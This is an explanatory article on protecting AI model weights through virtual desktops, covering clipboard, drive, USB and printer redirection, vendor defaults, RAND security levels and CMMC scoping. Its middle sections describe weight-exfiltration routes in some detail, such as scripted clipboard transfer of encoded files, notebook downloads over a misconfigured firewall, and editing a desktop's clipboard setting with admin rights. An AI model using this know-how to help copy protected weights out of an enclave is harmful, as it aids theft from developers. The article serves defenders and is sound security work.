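# Virtual desktops and clipboard restrictions for researchers working with protected AI model weights

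## What is a weight-holding enclave, and why enter it through a virtual desktop?

A trained AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model gives good answers, and anyone who then copies them can run the model. A developer can therefore keep the weights on guarded servers and let researchers work on them through a virtual desktop. This desktop runs on one of those servers and sends the researcher's own computer only a picture of the screen, with copy-paste and file transfer turned off.

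### Why a copy is valuable, and why people work near it anyway

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US policy institute RAND compared the resources needed to make weights with those needed to use them. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the developers also needed data and technique. A thief with a copy of the weights needs computing power, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and knowledge of the architecture, meaning how the parts of the network fit together, which the thief might work out from the weights. These prices are for 2023 models, but the argument rests on the enormous gap between them.

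A thief could also run a stolen model without the developer's safeguards and would have no commercial reputation to protect. Closed models, whose developers keep the weights and sell access, are on average more capable than models with published weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank the field's needs. The leaders ranked a national policy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important.

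Locking the weights away from everyone works well enough for most uses. Someone chatting with a model sends text to a server and gets text back without accessing the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists this as black-box access.

Some research can't be done this way. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, which changes its weights. Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the intermediate values its layers compute while processing an input, to learn how it arrives at an answer. When a training run goes wrong, somebody has to open a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through, and look for the fault. In each case, a person runs a few lines of code, looks at the result and decides what to try next. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that some of this work needs direct access to the parameters, which an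 ordinary programming interface does not give.

The access needed for such research is very close to the access needed to copy the weights. Outside evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities face the same problem. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a deepest level of access that includes activations, gradients (the signals used in training to determine which way to move each weight) and fine-tuning with a loss function the evaluator chooses. A loss function is the formula that scores how wrong the model's output is. RAND warns that an engineer who can run a model with an arbitrary loss function can easily extract the weights this way. It adds that popular debugging and interpretability software already gives its users full access to the weights.

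*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for sites that expect attack by the most capable states, puts interpretability and fine-tuning inside "Weight Enclaves" and prohibits interactive coding there. All code must be tested and signed before it runs. A researcher under that rule could still study a model's activations, but not by writing and running code one line at a time. A virtual desktop suits developers who allow interactive coding and accept that a trusted researcher will have broad access to the weights. These developers try to control what leaves her working environment.

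### A morning inside

That place is the enclave: a closed group of servers and networks that holds protected material and controls what enters and leaves. The researcher sits outside it at an endpoint, usually a laptop. Between the two is the virtual desktop, which the IRS, the US tax authority, describes as a desktop operating system in a virtual machine on a central server. (A virtual machine is a simulated computer; one physical server can run many.)

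Suppose a researcher at an AI company has to find out why a training run failed overnight. AI laboratories publish little about their internal workspaces, so this example is based on university enclaves built for medical and other sensitive data, with a model checkpoint in place of the patient records. The login follows the University of Virginia's user guide, *Ivy and Rio Secure Environment*.

She starts a VPN, which makes an encrypted connection to the closed network, and a small program checks whether her laptop meets the security rules, including having anti-malware software. She types her password and approves the login on her phone. Then she opens a remote-desktop application and enters the private address of her virtual machine, whose desktop appears in the window. It looks ordinary but has no internet access.

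The machine behind the virtual desktop is small. Virginia's basic machine has 4 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, too little to run a large model, so the researcher requests time on a bigger server elsewhere in the enclave through a scheduler. Virginia's largest server has eight graphics processors with 141 gigabytes of memory each, about 1.1 terabytes in all. She opens a notebook, a document in which she can write code, run it and see the result directly underneath. The first lines load the checkpoint, moving hundreds of gigabytes from the enclave's storage into the server's memory. Her laptop receives only a slightly changed picture of the notebook.

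The next lines feed the model some test sentences and plot how strongly each layer responds. One layer responds much more strongly than the others. She wants a colleague's opinion, so she copies the plot, switches to the chat program on her laptop and presses paste.

Either nothing happens or the chat receives whatever she last copied on the laptop, because her copy command put the plot on the virtual machine's clipboard and the chat program reads the laptop's. Only a redirection feature, which links parts of the endpoint to the virtual desktop, would connect the two clipboards, and her employer has turned it off.

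Operators of real enclaves restrict the clipboard in slightly different ways. Duke University's *Copying Data from Your Local Computer to the PNR* describes a one-way clipboard that lets users of its protected network paste data in but not copy anything out. At CSC, the Finnish computing centre for research, users must re-enable pasting each time they start a session. The Data Safe Haven, a design for secure research from the Alan Turing Institute in London, allows or blocks copy-paste depending on how sensitive the data is.

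The researcher's colleague can still log in to the enclave and look at the plot there, if he has permission. She can also send the image out through an airlock, a route for files where transfers are reviewed and logged. Clipboard restrictions also don't prevent her from typing into the chat that the values in layer 31 have grown far too large.

### Three ways to arrange the work

Her employer could have spared her all this by letting her keep the checkpoint on the laptop. Until recently, medical researchers at UMass Chan Medical School in Massachusetts worked in roughly this way, receiving clinical data by encrypted email and saving it on their own devices. Zai, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing virtual desktops for clinical research at an academic health center*, report that the IT department did not comprehensively manage or encrypt those devices, so every downloaded spreadsheet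 was a privacy risk. The school moved to virtual desktops largely for this reason.

If a researcher keeps model weights on her laptop, they are there when she takes it through an airport and when malware gets onto it. A model of a terabyte or more would be awkward to carry around, but smaller ones fit easily. RAND rules out storing weights on laptops at the second of its five security levels, which allows them only on servers. It is also concerned about stray copies on servers, since researchers may copy a model to another machine just to use it.

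A terminal session is the usual compromise. The researcher types commands in a text window on her laptop, and a server inside the enclave runs them and returns text. Virginia's users can reach their Linux machines this way. The weights stay on the server unless she copies them off it. Many engineers like the arrangement because sending text is fast and uses little bandwidth.

The same connection can also carry files. SSH, the standard protocol for these sessions, comes with tools that copy a file to the laptop in one command. An administrator can disable these tools, but printing a file on the screen also sends its contents to the laptop, where the terminal program can record everything it displays. So even a careful user ends up with some data on her laptop, such as scrolled-back output, perhaps a log, and any plot she fetched because a text window couldn't show it, and a careless or dishonest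 user may end up with much more.

Under Virginia's guide, people can also open notebooks in the laptop's own browser. This looks much like a virtual desktop but works more like the terminal session, because the server sends the browser the notebook's actual text and each plot as an image, and an ordinary browser can save both. To keep the plot inside the enclave, the browser that displays the notebook has to run on the server as well.

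When a researcher uses a virtual desktop with transfer turned off, every program that opens an enclave file runs inside the enclave. Her laptop sends keystrokes and mouse movements and receives a stream of images. ND-ISAC's *The Role of VDI for CMMC White Paper* (2025), written for US defence contractors, describes the endpoint as merely a conduit for that traffic. When she disconnects, the laptop should hold the connection software and its settings, but no file from the enclave.

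The word "should" is needed because the laptop still displays whatever she sees and handles her password. ND-ISAC says that virtual desktops do not replace security on the endpoint. The *Secure Compute Research Environment User Guide* from the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) strongly discourages access from public kiosks or friends' computers, where a hidden program might record keystrokes. Someone who captures a login that way may be able to open the same desktop.

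The virtual desktop closes only the route between the server and the laptop. It doesn't secure the enclave's other connections or restrict what the researcher can read once she is inside. If her virtual machine could reach the internet, she could upload the checkpoint from there even with her clipboard off, so the network around the desktop must be closed too. Virginia's machines can't reach the internet, and most files move through a separate transfer server.

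### Patient records and weight files

Much of the published experience with these desktops comes from trusted research environments, which are enclaves where approved researchers analyse sensitive personal or official data. *The Secure Data Environment*, a guide from the London hospital group Barts Health, describes the basic restrictions: users have no direct internet access and cannot freely upload or download data. These environments serve researchers from many departments and institutions, so their operators publish user guides and occasionally a case report that includes complaints. AI companies have less reason to publish such material, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some have made no public commitments on securing weights.

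The comparison is fairly good evidence about working conditions. The UMass Chan desktops came with Jupyter notebooks, R and Git, and had served 46 people by February 2023, some of them building machine-learning models. Harvard University's *Virtual desktop instance (VDI) for regulated data* offers machines with graphics processors. Researchers who wait for a screen to redraw or can't paste an error message into a search engine have the same problem whether the server holds blood tests or a language model.

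It is much weaker as evidence about what counts as a leak. A few lines from a hospital database can reveal that a particular person has a particular disease, and the harm is then complete, so staff in these environments watch very small amounts of text. NHS Digital's *Copy and pasting code into SDE*, a guide for users of English health data, warns that pasting in more than 1 kilobyte (about 1,000 characters) alerts the service team, who will ask what it was, even though text going in is less worrying than text coming out.

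A few lines from a weight file are meaningless numbers. A thief would need a large part of the file to use it, and copying a terabyte one kilobyte at a time would take a billion pastes. RAND can therefore suggest, as one acceptable design, that approved researchers take out a gigabyte of output a month for any purpose, which is a million times the amount that prompts a query from the NHS team. Thiergart and colleagues also cap the outgoing traffic of their Weight Enclaves, which they say works only if the models are much larger than the outputs that researchers need.

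How much of the file a thief would need is less settled. RAND thinks a quarter of some models might already give dangerous capabilities, and that a thief could store each weight with less precision and still get good performance. It doubts that 1 percent would be of much use, but warns that this may change. "Most of the file" is a reasonable rule of thumb, though it probably overstates how much a thief needs.

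A weight enclave also holds secrets other than the weights. A researcher's notebook may show an algorithmic insight, a technique or piece of design knowledge that improves AI systems, and this often fits on one page. RAND left such secrets out of its scope, partly because an engineer can carry architecture details out in their head. These secrets are more like hospital records than like weights, because leaking a few lines can do the damage, so a clipboard restriction that blocks even one paragraph can protect something valuable.

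The users differ too. Researchers at Virginia get access project by project, after an ethics board has approved the study, and many of them probably do only some of their work in the enclave. An engineer who debugs checkpoints may spend every working day in one, so she is more used to its inconveniences but also has more reason to want them removed.

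## How does a virtual desktop show work without releasing files?

The endpoint receives only pictures of the screen, so a file can reach it only through another connection, either a redirection that an administrator has left on or a route that bypasses the virtual desktop.

### From the login to the first picture

The user sees only a few steps. At the University of Vermont (UVM), which runs an enclave for sensitive research data, they are nearly the same as at Virginia. According to UVM's *Secure Enclave Instance Quick Start Guide*, the user connects to the VPN, opens Omnissa's connection program Horizon, and logs in. She then picks her part of the enclave from a list and sees a Windows desktop, which can take up to several minutes to appear the first time. At UCSB, the same kind of desktop opens in a web browser.

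Microsoft has published the full sequence for connecting to Azure Virtual Desktop, its service for organisations that run virtual desktops in its cloud. A login service checks who the user is and returns a token, a piece of data that proves the login succeeded. Her connection program passes the token to a directory service and gets back digitally signed files listing the desktops she may open. When she picks one, the program connects to a gateway, a server between the outside network and the desktops. Microsoft runs many gateways, which its service sorts by delay into groups of 10 milliseconds, and it chooses the gateway with the fewest connections in the fastest group. The gateway checks the request and passes it to the broker, a service that keeps track of the machines and assigns one to her.

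The machine that runs the desktop, which Microsoft calls a session host, accepts no incoming connections. When it starts up, it opens an outgoing connection to the broker and keeps it open. The broker uses this connection to start the session by having the session host connect to the same gateway that the laptop has reached. The gateway relays data between them, and the laptop and the session host then set up a second encrypted connection inside the relayed one.

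This mostly helps an enclave, because its firewall can block every incoming connection to the desktops. But the firewall must let them connect outwards to the vendor's gateway and broker, so they can't sit on a network with no way out. Windows 365, a Microsoft service that gives users machines called Cloud PCs, also needs outgoing connections. According to Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 365 Enterprise and Windows 365 Flex*, since April 2026 administrators can't create new Cloud PCs on their own network while it blocks any of three groups of Microsoft addresses. A developer that doesn't want another company's servers in the path can run its own gateway and broker, using software from Citrix or Omnissa.

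Once the session is running, the researcher's laptop sends a short message identifying each key she presses. The session host passes the key press to the notebook, which adds a letter to a line of code. The host then finds the part of the screen that changed, compresses a picture of it and sends that to the laptop, which decompresses the picture and displays it in the window. She sees the letter she typed only after this round trip, which is why delay matters so much to people who write code all day.

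Compression is necessary because raw pictures are large. An uncompressed picture of a 1920 by 1080 screen takes about 6 megabytes, and sending thirty a second would need about 1.5 gigabits per second, more than most home connections provide. Typing a letter changes only a few hundred pixels, so the update takes very little data. Scrolling through a page of plots takes much more because it changes most of the window.

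The laptop therefore receives an image of the notebook but not its text. It also receives very little of the model. A checkpoint may fill hundreds of gigabytes of the server's memory, while the bar chart on the researcher's screen compresses to perhaps 100 kilobytes.

### What each redirection carries

Redirections use the same connection as the screen image but travel in separate streams, which Microsoft calls virtual channels. Microsoft describes each channel as having two parts, a program on the server and a module that the connection software loads on the user's computer. If either part is missing, the channel can't carry data.

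The clipboard channel links the clipboard on the researcher's computer to the one on the virtual desktop. According to Microsoft, when the channel is fully on, the researcher can copy text, images and whole files in either direction.

Drive redirection makes the laptop's disks available inside the session. The server presents them to its programs as another hard drive and passes every read and write across the connection, according to Microsoft's protocol specification. The researcher could then save a checkpoint to her laptop with an ordinary "Save as", and a script could copy a whole folder. This is the most dangerous redirection for weights because it can copy a large file whole. VMware, which owned Horizon before Omnissa did, recommended it to users whose data was too large for the clipboard. When the desktop runs in a browser, drive redirection only allows uploading and downloading files,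 according to Microsoft's *Compare the clients*.

USB redirection comes in two kinds. High-level redirection handles one type of device, such as a webcam, and passes on only what that type needs. Low-level redirection forwards the raw USB traffic, so the device behaves as if it were plugged into the server. Microsoft's *Configure USB redirection on Windows over the Remote Desktop Protocol* lists some limits. The server needs the device's driver, the laptop must run Windows, and the laptop can't use the device while the session has it. Microsoft designed the feature for local networks with a delay under 20 milliseconds.

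People mostly want low-level redirection for unusual equipment. According to AWS's *Amazon WorkSpaces announces USB redirection support for DCV WorkSpaces* (2025), AWS customers can now connect card readers and 3D mice to their virtual desktops. Redirection can let malware in as well as data out. Help Net Security's *Microsoft boosts default security of Windows 365 Cloud PCs* describes a USB stick on the laptop that drops malware into the session. AWS added USB redirection to a product already in use, so an administrator who checked every type of redirection in 2024 would have had one more to check by the end of 2025.

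Printer redirection sends a print job from the session to a printer on the laptop. Microsoft's *Configure printer redirection over the Remote Desktop Protocol* says the session uses a general driver and the laptop supplies the printer's own driver. If the printer is actually a program that writes PDF files, a notebook printed in the session arrives on the laptop as a document. This is impractical for stealing a terabyte of weights, but it works for a two-page description of a training method. For people who must print, AWS's *Data Loss Prevention* suggests a printer on the organisation's network, which keeps the job off the laptop.

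Microphone and camera redirection carry sound and video into the session so that the researcher can join a call from inside the desktop, but they don't bring files out. The camera setting controls the laptop's own webcam and doesn't prevent someone from photographing the screen with a phone. Sound from the desktop does travel out, and by default it plays on the laptop, according to Microsoft's reference list of these settings, *Supported RDP properties*. A program in the session could in principle encode a file as sound and play it. That would be very slow, but a desktop for debugging models rarely needs sound, so turning it off causes little inconvenience.

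### The settings for the clipboard

Turning off clipboard redirection stops the researcher from copying and pasting between her own computer and the virtual machine. She can still copy an error message from a notebook into a code editor, because both programs use the virtual machine's own clipboard. According to the guidance in AWS's table, disabling the clipboard doesn't disable copy and paste within the session.

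Administrators can also allow copying in only one direction. Horizon has long had four clipboard settings: off, both ways, inward only and outward only. Inward only is the usual compromise. Duke uses it, and AWS recommends it where people need to bring data into the session. Outward only makes sense where the main worry is hostile code coming in and the results are harmless to release. A weight enclave has nearly the opposite problem, since the main worry there is weights getting out.

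Other settings limit the type of content that can be copied. Microsoft lets an administrator choose one of five levels for each direction: nothing, plain text, text and images, and two further levels that add formatted text and web-page code. None of the levels includes files. Citrix, another large maker of virtual desktops, uses a list of permitted formats. Its *How to restrict the copy/paste operations on pictures* gives the four text formats to allow to keep pictures inside the virtual desktop.

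If a text-only clipboard allows copying out of the virtual desktop, a user can still take model weights out through it, one piece at a time. A short program can write any file as a string of ordinary letters and digits, using about four characters for every three bytes, and another can turn the string back into the file. The user can also copy out an algorithmic insight in plain English, without any encoding.

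Citrix's *Clipboard transfer size limits* describes a cap on the data moved in each copy-and-paste operation, which is off by default. VMware set a fixed maximum of 65,535 kilobytes for Horizon and advised staying at or below 16 megabytes for better speed. At the maximum, one copy could hold about 50 megabytes of a checkpoint written as text, so a terabyte would take about 20,000 copies. That is too many to make by hand, but a script in the session could put each piece on the clipboard while a script on the laptop saved it. On a fast line, the two scripts might finish within a day.

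A one-kilobyte clipboard limit would probably prevent someone from copying out a large model's weights, but it still leaves room for a paragraph of notes on a training method. These limits apply to each copy operation rather than to a daily or monthly total, so an administrator who wants to limit the total has to count the copies separately.

Newer products let restrictions depend on where the data is going or who the user is. Citrix has a setting that lets users copy between approved sessions without the data reaching the laptop's clipboard. This would help a researcher who keeps two desktops open in the same enclave. Amazon DCV, the connection software behind Amazon's virtual desktops, has separate permissions for display, clipboard, file upload and file download, and an administrator can grant each to a person or a group.

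Microsoft released a more elaborate version, *Context-based Redirections (Preview)*, in public preview in June 2026. Under it, the same researcher might be able to use the clipboard on a company-managed laptop but not on her own. This protects against malware on a poorly maintained machine, but it is less useful against a dishonest insider, who can log in from the managed laptop.

### Why the server has to enforce the rule

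Windows has a setting that turns off the clipboard link on the laptop. Microsoft describes it as an optional way to exclude particular devices while most users keep the clipboard. It would be a weak barrier on its own, because anyone with administrator rights on the laptop can change the setting back, and anyone without them can connect from a different laptop. Microsoft also publishes the specifications of its remote-desktop protocol, so someone could write or download a connection program that ignores the setting.

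None of this helps if the server's half of the channel is off, because no program there will send the clipboard, however often the laptop's software requests it. The direction and content settings in Azure Virtual Desktop work this way. Administrators apply them to the session hosts, and Microsoft notes that they don't depend on a particular connection program or its version. Horizon administrators also set the direction through policies for the Horizon Agent, which runs on the remote machine, according to Omnissa's *Copying and Pasting Content* (2026).

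The researcher works on the same remote machine that enforces the clipboard rule, so she may be able to change it. On Amazon's Linux desktops, the rule is one line in a configuration file, which AWS tells administrators to edit with elevated rights. A researcher with those rights can change "disabled" to "enabled", then disconnect and reconnect. Researchers usually want the rights for innocent reasons, since installing a driver or a system library often requires them. The operators of a weight enclave therefore have to withhold the rights and provide another way to install software, or else enforce the rule from a machine the researcher doesn't control.

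Azure Virtual Desktop has a second switch of this kind, which the administrator sets for the host pool (a group of session hosts with shared settings) in Microsoft's portal rather than on the desktop. Microsoft says that if the host pool and the session host disagree, the more restrictive setting applies. Under that rule, a researcher's loosening of the setting on her own desktop would have no effect while the pool's switch was off.

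Controls on the endpoint are still a useful addition. Microsoft describes them as a way to vary the rules by user group or device type, on top of the central settings. They can also block screenshots, which only software on the laptop can do once the image of the desktop has reached it.

### What the products do before anyone changes a setting

Until 2025, Microsoft's services came with the main redirections on, and an administrator who wanted a closed desktop had to turn each one off. In April 2025, *Host pool redirection defaults changing in Azure Virtual Desktop* (Su, 2025) announced that clipboard, drive, USB and printer redirection would be off by default in new host pools. In June, *Enhanced security defaults for Windows 365 Cloud PCs* (Su, 2025) announced the same change for new Cloud PCs and for existing ones that an administrator rebuilds, to be rolled out gradually from the second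 half of the year. Microsoft wanted to prevent data theft and malware injection.

Microsoft did turn redirection off by default, but it left existing host pools as they were, and an administrator can switch any of the four types back on. Some shared Cloud PCs keep the old settings even after a rebuild, if the administrator starts it from the device's overview page instead of the policy page. USB mice, keyboards and webcams still work because they use high-level redirection, and the change affects only low-level redirection.

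Microsoft's defaults also leave several smaller routes open. One gives the session access to devices, such as digital cameras, that use either of two common protocols for media files. Many phones use one of these protocols and can store files. Another default passes serial ports through to the session. Smart cards are also on by default, which is reasonable because people use them to log in. A stricter setting elsewhere may block any of these routes, but someone guarding weights would have to check each one.

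Other vendors have different defaults. Citrix allows clipboard copying in both directions, as does AWS on its Linux desktops. In the older VMware documentation for Horizon, the default allows copying only into the virtual desktop. These companies sell mostly to ordinary offices, where users complain quickly if they can't copy and paste, so their defaults are weak evidence about what a weight enclave should use.

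Microsoft's documents are not fully consistent. Microsoft says the most restrictive setting applies, but Su says the host pool's settings override the others. The clipboard page also gives the old default in one paragraph and the new one further down. After the change, customers commenting under Su's June announcement reported trouble getting the clipboard back, and at least one had followed the official instructions without success. The same customer wrote that Microsoft's support staff had reproduced the problem on their own systems. These reports are a good reason to test the finished desktop by trying to copy text, a picture and a file in each direction, and to repeat the test after every update.

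### The exits that have nothing to do with redirection

Turning off every redirection closes the virtual desktop's own routes for moving files, but the programs on the desktop may have others. The desktops that Zai and colleagues set up at UMass Chan came with notebooks, Git, the Chrome browser and PuTTY, which opens terminal sessions on other machines. A model researcher would want much the same programs, and each of them can move a file if the network allows it.

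A web browser with internet access is the easiest way to move a file out without using the clipboard, because the researcher can attach the file to a webmail message or upload it to online storage. An email program also works. Attachment size limits make it awkward to email a checkpoint, but a page of notes on a new training method fits easily.

Code hosting is easier to overlook because sending code to a shared server is a normal part of the work. Git will upload any file the user adds to a project, not only code. Notebooks make the problem worse because they store results along with code. A researcher who uploads one to an outside service to share twenty lines of code may also upload every plot and printed value in it. The usual solution is a code server inside the enclave, but it needs checking too, because such servers can automatically copy projects to a second server elsewhere.

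Terminal connections can carry other programs' traffic. With SSH's port forwarding feature, the researcher can run one command on her laptop to make a notebook server inside the enclave appear at a local address in her own browser. Engineers do this every day because it is convenient. An administrator can turn off port forwarding in the SSH server, but a user who can run her own programs on that server can often build a substitute. A more reliable approach is to have the enclave's terminal servers accept connections only from virtual desktops, so that no terminal session begins on a laptop.

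The general way to block the outward routes is a firewall that stops all outgoing connections from the desktops and the larger servers except those on a short list. The list will contain the airlock through which approved files leave and, if a vendor runs the gateway, the desktop service's addresses. Vermont's enclave has a similar transfer service for bringing data in.

Notebooks need separate attention because they come with a download button. Suppose an AI company has turned off the clipboard and every other redirection. Its notebooks run on a server in the enclave, and a researcher is supposed to open each one at its web address, using the browser on her virtual desktop. But the firewall also accepts connections from any laptop on the company's VPN, perhaps because someone needed this during the first month and nobody removed the rule.

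A researcher who finds the virtual desktop slow might open her notebook's address in her laptop's browser instead. The page looks the same, but the laptop now receives the notebook's contents rather than a picture of them. When she chooses "Download" from the file menu to keep a copy of her code, the file saved to her laptop also contains all her plots and printed results.

The notebook's file list has the same download button for every other file she can read, including the checkpoint. If the checkpoint is 200 files of 5 gigabytes each, a connection of 500 megabits per second can download each file in 80 seconds and the full terabyte in about four and a half hours. Disabling the clipboard doesn't prevent this, because none of the traffic passes through the virtual desktop.

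Removing the firewall rule works better than hiding the download button. Hiding the button would stop the accident with the notebook file but not a deliberate theft, since the researcher can run any code she likes, and a few lines can write a file's contents into the page as text for the laptop's browser to save. If the notebook server instead accepts connections only from virtual desktops, she has to open the page there, and the download button saves the file to the virtual machine's disk, which is inside the enclave. An administrator can check in a minute that laptops are blocked by typing the notebook's address into a laptop's browser with the VPN connected. The page should fail to load.

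## What do guidelines require, and what do AI laboratories say they do?

RAND has published two sets of security levels for AI developers, one for weights and one for algorithmic insights. The clipboard rule is in the second. The first, *Securing AI Model Weights*, covers where a developer stores the weights and which programs may read them, and a developer could follow those rules without setting up a virtual desktop.

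Both sets have five levels, and each level should stop a particular class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | About 100 people with a state's support | A year | Up to $10 million |
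| 5 | About 1,000 people with a state's support | Years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND counts insiders as level 3 attackers because they already have access, although they have much less money than a criminal group. It leaves them out of level 2 and warns that they are one of the biggest risks for a developer that protects only against level 2 attackers. Clipboard restrictions mostly constrain people who have already logged in, so they matter mainly from level 3 upwards.

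RAND doesn't say which level a developer should reach. It offers the levels as a rough guide to what experts expect, not as a certification standard.

### Weights: from servers to permitted interfaces

At level 2, which keeps weights off laptops, researchers connect from the internal network or through a VPN. They confirm their identity with a hardware security key and must do so again after a short period, such as 60 seconds. The servers record every access in a log that nobody can edit. The same protections apply to any copy of the weights on another server. A virtual desktop or a terminal session would fit these rules.

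Level 3 is much stricter. RAND wants to stop even authorised researchers from reading the weights directly, because anyone who can read the whole file can easily copy it. The researcher in the earlier example could no longer start her morning by loading a checkpoint on an ordinary server in the enclave. She would have to use what RAND calls a permitted interface, and RAND suggests three.

With the first, she never handles the weights. The security team reviews a small set of functions and certifies that they would be hard to misuse for copying the weights. An ordinary user sends text and gets text back. A researcher who wants to fine-tune the model gets two more functions. One accepts the lists of numbers that represent an input and returns the final layer's output. The other accepts gradients for the final layer and returns the gradients for the input. These functions reveal nothing about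 the layers in between, so they wouldn't have helped her find the layer that responded too strongly.

The review also has to consider what a function can do when someone calls it many times. A short loop can retrieve every weight in the model through a function that returns only one weight per call.

The second interface suits exploratory work better. Researchers can run any code on a server that holds the weights, but the system limits how much output can leave. RAND suggests keeping the yearly total below 1 percent of the size of the weights, and gives 400 kilobytes an hour as an example limit. For a one-terabyte model, that limit allows about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35 percent.

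RAND reasons that researchers can't read more than about 100 bits per second, or 45 kilobytes an hour, so this limit leaves plenty of room for text. But four bar charts of 100 kilobytes each would use up the hour's allowance, and a virtual desktop sends pictures all day. A developer therefore can't sensibly put this limit on the connection between the desktop and the laptop. The limit would have to apply further inside the enclave, between the server that holds the weights and the virtual desktop. The screen could then change as often as the work required, because the desktop would hold only results already sent under the limit.

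RAND's monthly quota of 1 gigabyte per researcher is looser. A researcher who used all of it would take out 1.2 percent of a terabyte in a year, slightly more than RAND's own suggested total, and would need 83 years to take out the whole terabyte. RAND gives 50 as an example of a cap on the number of accounts with a quota, and 50 accounts together could take it out in 20 months. RAND also advises developers to assume that a thief needs only a tenth of the file or less, which would take the same 50 accounts two months. Fifty researchers are unlikely to all be dishonest, but a hacker might steal many logins at once, so the developer has to limit the total as well as each person's share.

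The third interface is a sealed room where the researcher works on a computer with no outside network connection and no working ports. Security staff make sure that no electronic device enters or leaves. She can run any code and produce any amount of output, because she can take out only what she remembers or writes on paper. A virtual desktop that she opens from home can't qualify, since it needs an outside network connection.

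A virtual desktop with its clipboard disabled therefore doesn't meet level 3 by itself. It comes closest to the second interface, because the researcher can run her own code, but it lacks that interface's limit on output. Level 3 also bars less secure programs from the machines that store weights, so a desktop with a browser and an email program should run on separate hardware.

At level 4, the limit on output must be built into the hardware, so that a researcher with administrator rights on the server can't simply edit it. At level 5, the developer keeps all weights on a completely isolated network, except those it needs to serve customers. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5.

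RAND based its levels partly on interviews with 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies. The experts disagreed about some of the main measures. For example, some thought limits on output were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work.

The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access. Some wanted to limit it to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's level 3 allows 100 people to run their own code under an output limit, 50 to use the sealed room and 20 to make copies of the weights.

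### Algorithmic insights: the clipboard rule

A limit of 400 kilobytes an hour does not stop one page of notes from leaving the enclave. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem with RAND's second set of levels, which adds measures to each of the levels for weights. A developer can still choose different levels for the two kinds of secret, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

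Their first two levels mostly require ordinary office security. Companies encrypt laptops, manage them centrally, approve browser extensions, and share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. A researcher under these rules could keep code and notes on her laptop. The authors think it is unavoidable that some research stays outside a central server, because insights exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

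The clipboard rule comes at level 3 and covers endpoints and remote-access environments, which would include a virtual desktop. The developer sets policies there that limit or block screenshots, printing, and clipboard copying to unmanaged programs or devices (ones the developer doesn't control). Someone has to explicitly authorise each exception, and the developer has to monitor it.

This rule is weaker than turning the clipboard off. A developer may "limit" copying instead of blocking it, so a clipboard that carries only short pieces of text might comply. A one-way clipboard like Duke's would also comply, because the rule covers only copying out. The rule also covers only unmanaged destinations. If the company controls both the laptop and the chat program on it, the researcher in the earlier example could paste her plot into the chat without breaking the rule as written, though her employer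 had chosen a stricter policy.

Other level 3 measures cover part of that gap. Staff label documents by sensitivity, and the file system uses the labels to block some copying. Monitoring tools watch the channels through which data could leave, and can block a transfer. Researchers also may not work on insights from their own laptops, even where a remote desktop would make this possible.

At level 4, researchers may connect remotely only from a few approved office locations, so they can no longer use the desktop at home or in a hotel. They can't use AI coding assistants that send code to an outside company. The operating system tracks data copied from sensitive files and stops programs from writing it to unapproved places, including by routes that a clipboard setting doesn't affect. Exit screening and bans on outside devices also begin at this level. At level 5, remote work on the protected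 insights ends. A developer could presumably still use virtual desktops, but only from terminals inside its secure sites.

These levels rest largely on expert judgement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 participants, ten in person and ten contributing separately. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Participants rated how feasible each type of attack was for each class of attacker and how well security measures would stop it. The team compared the two sets of ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strong, and later asked participants to comment on the draft. RAND's page dates the report 20 July 2026.

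The participants include four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in human spying, but only one person listed under AI research and one under AI safety. The group was therefore well equipped to judge how secrets leak, but less equipped to judge what it is like to debug a model without a clipboard. The authors don't rank the measures within a level, so they give no estimate of how much protection the clipboard rule adds.

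Measures that would slow research, hinder collaboration or change a company's culture were highly controversial among the experts. Experts on both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and that it was burdensome, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the burden in a particular company. The authors expect the burden to become noticeable at level 3 and to reshape the way a company works at levels 4 and 5. Their forecast doesn't include an estimate of how many minutes a day a researcher would lose.

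### The defence contractor's laptop

A US rule for defence contractors gives some companies a stronger reason to block the clipboard completely. Under the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the department verifies that contractors protect certain government information, including controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified.

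The rule sets out how to decide which of a contractor's machines an assessment covers. For an assessment at level 2 of the programme (unrelated to RAND's level 2), Department of Defense guidance sorts equipment into five categories from a table in section 170.19. Under that section, an endpoint is out of scope if the virtual desktop allows only keyboard, video and mouse signals through.

Clipboard redirection would break this condition, because protected text copied from the desktop would reach the laptop as text. A redirected drive or printer would also break it. The contractor would then have to count the laptop among the machines that handle protected information. The exemption therefore gives contractors a reason to keep these features off everywhere.

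The exemption treats the image on the screen as harmless, although a user can read a protected document there as easily as on paper. A laptop outside the assessment can still carry malware that records its screen.

CMMC protects government information, so it doesn't normally cover an AI company's own weights, but it overlaps with RAND's advice. ND-ISAC links level 2 of CMMC to NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard for protecting controlled unclassified information, and RAND includes that standard's measures in its level 3 for weights. RAND also expected developers to adopt the measures from the highest CMMC level once the government had finished defining them.

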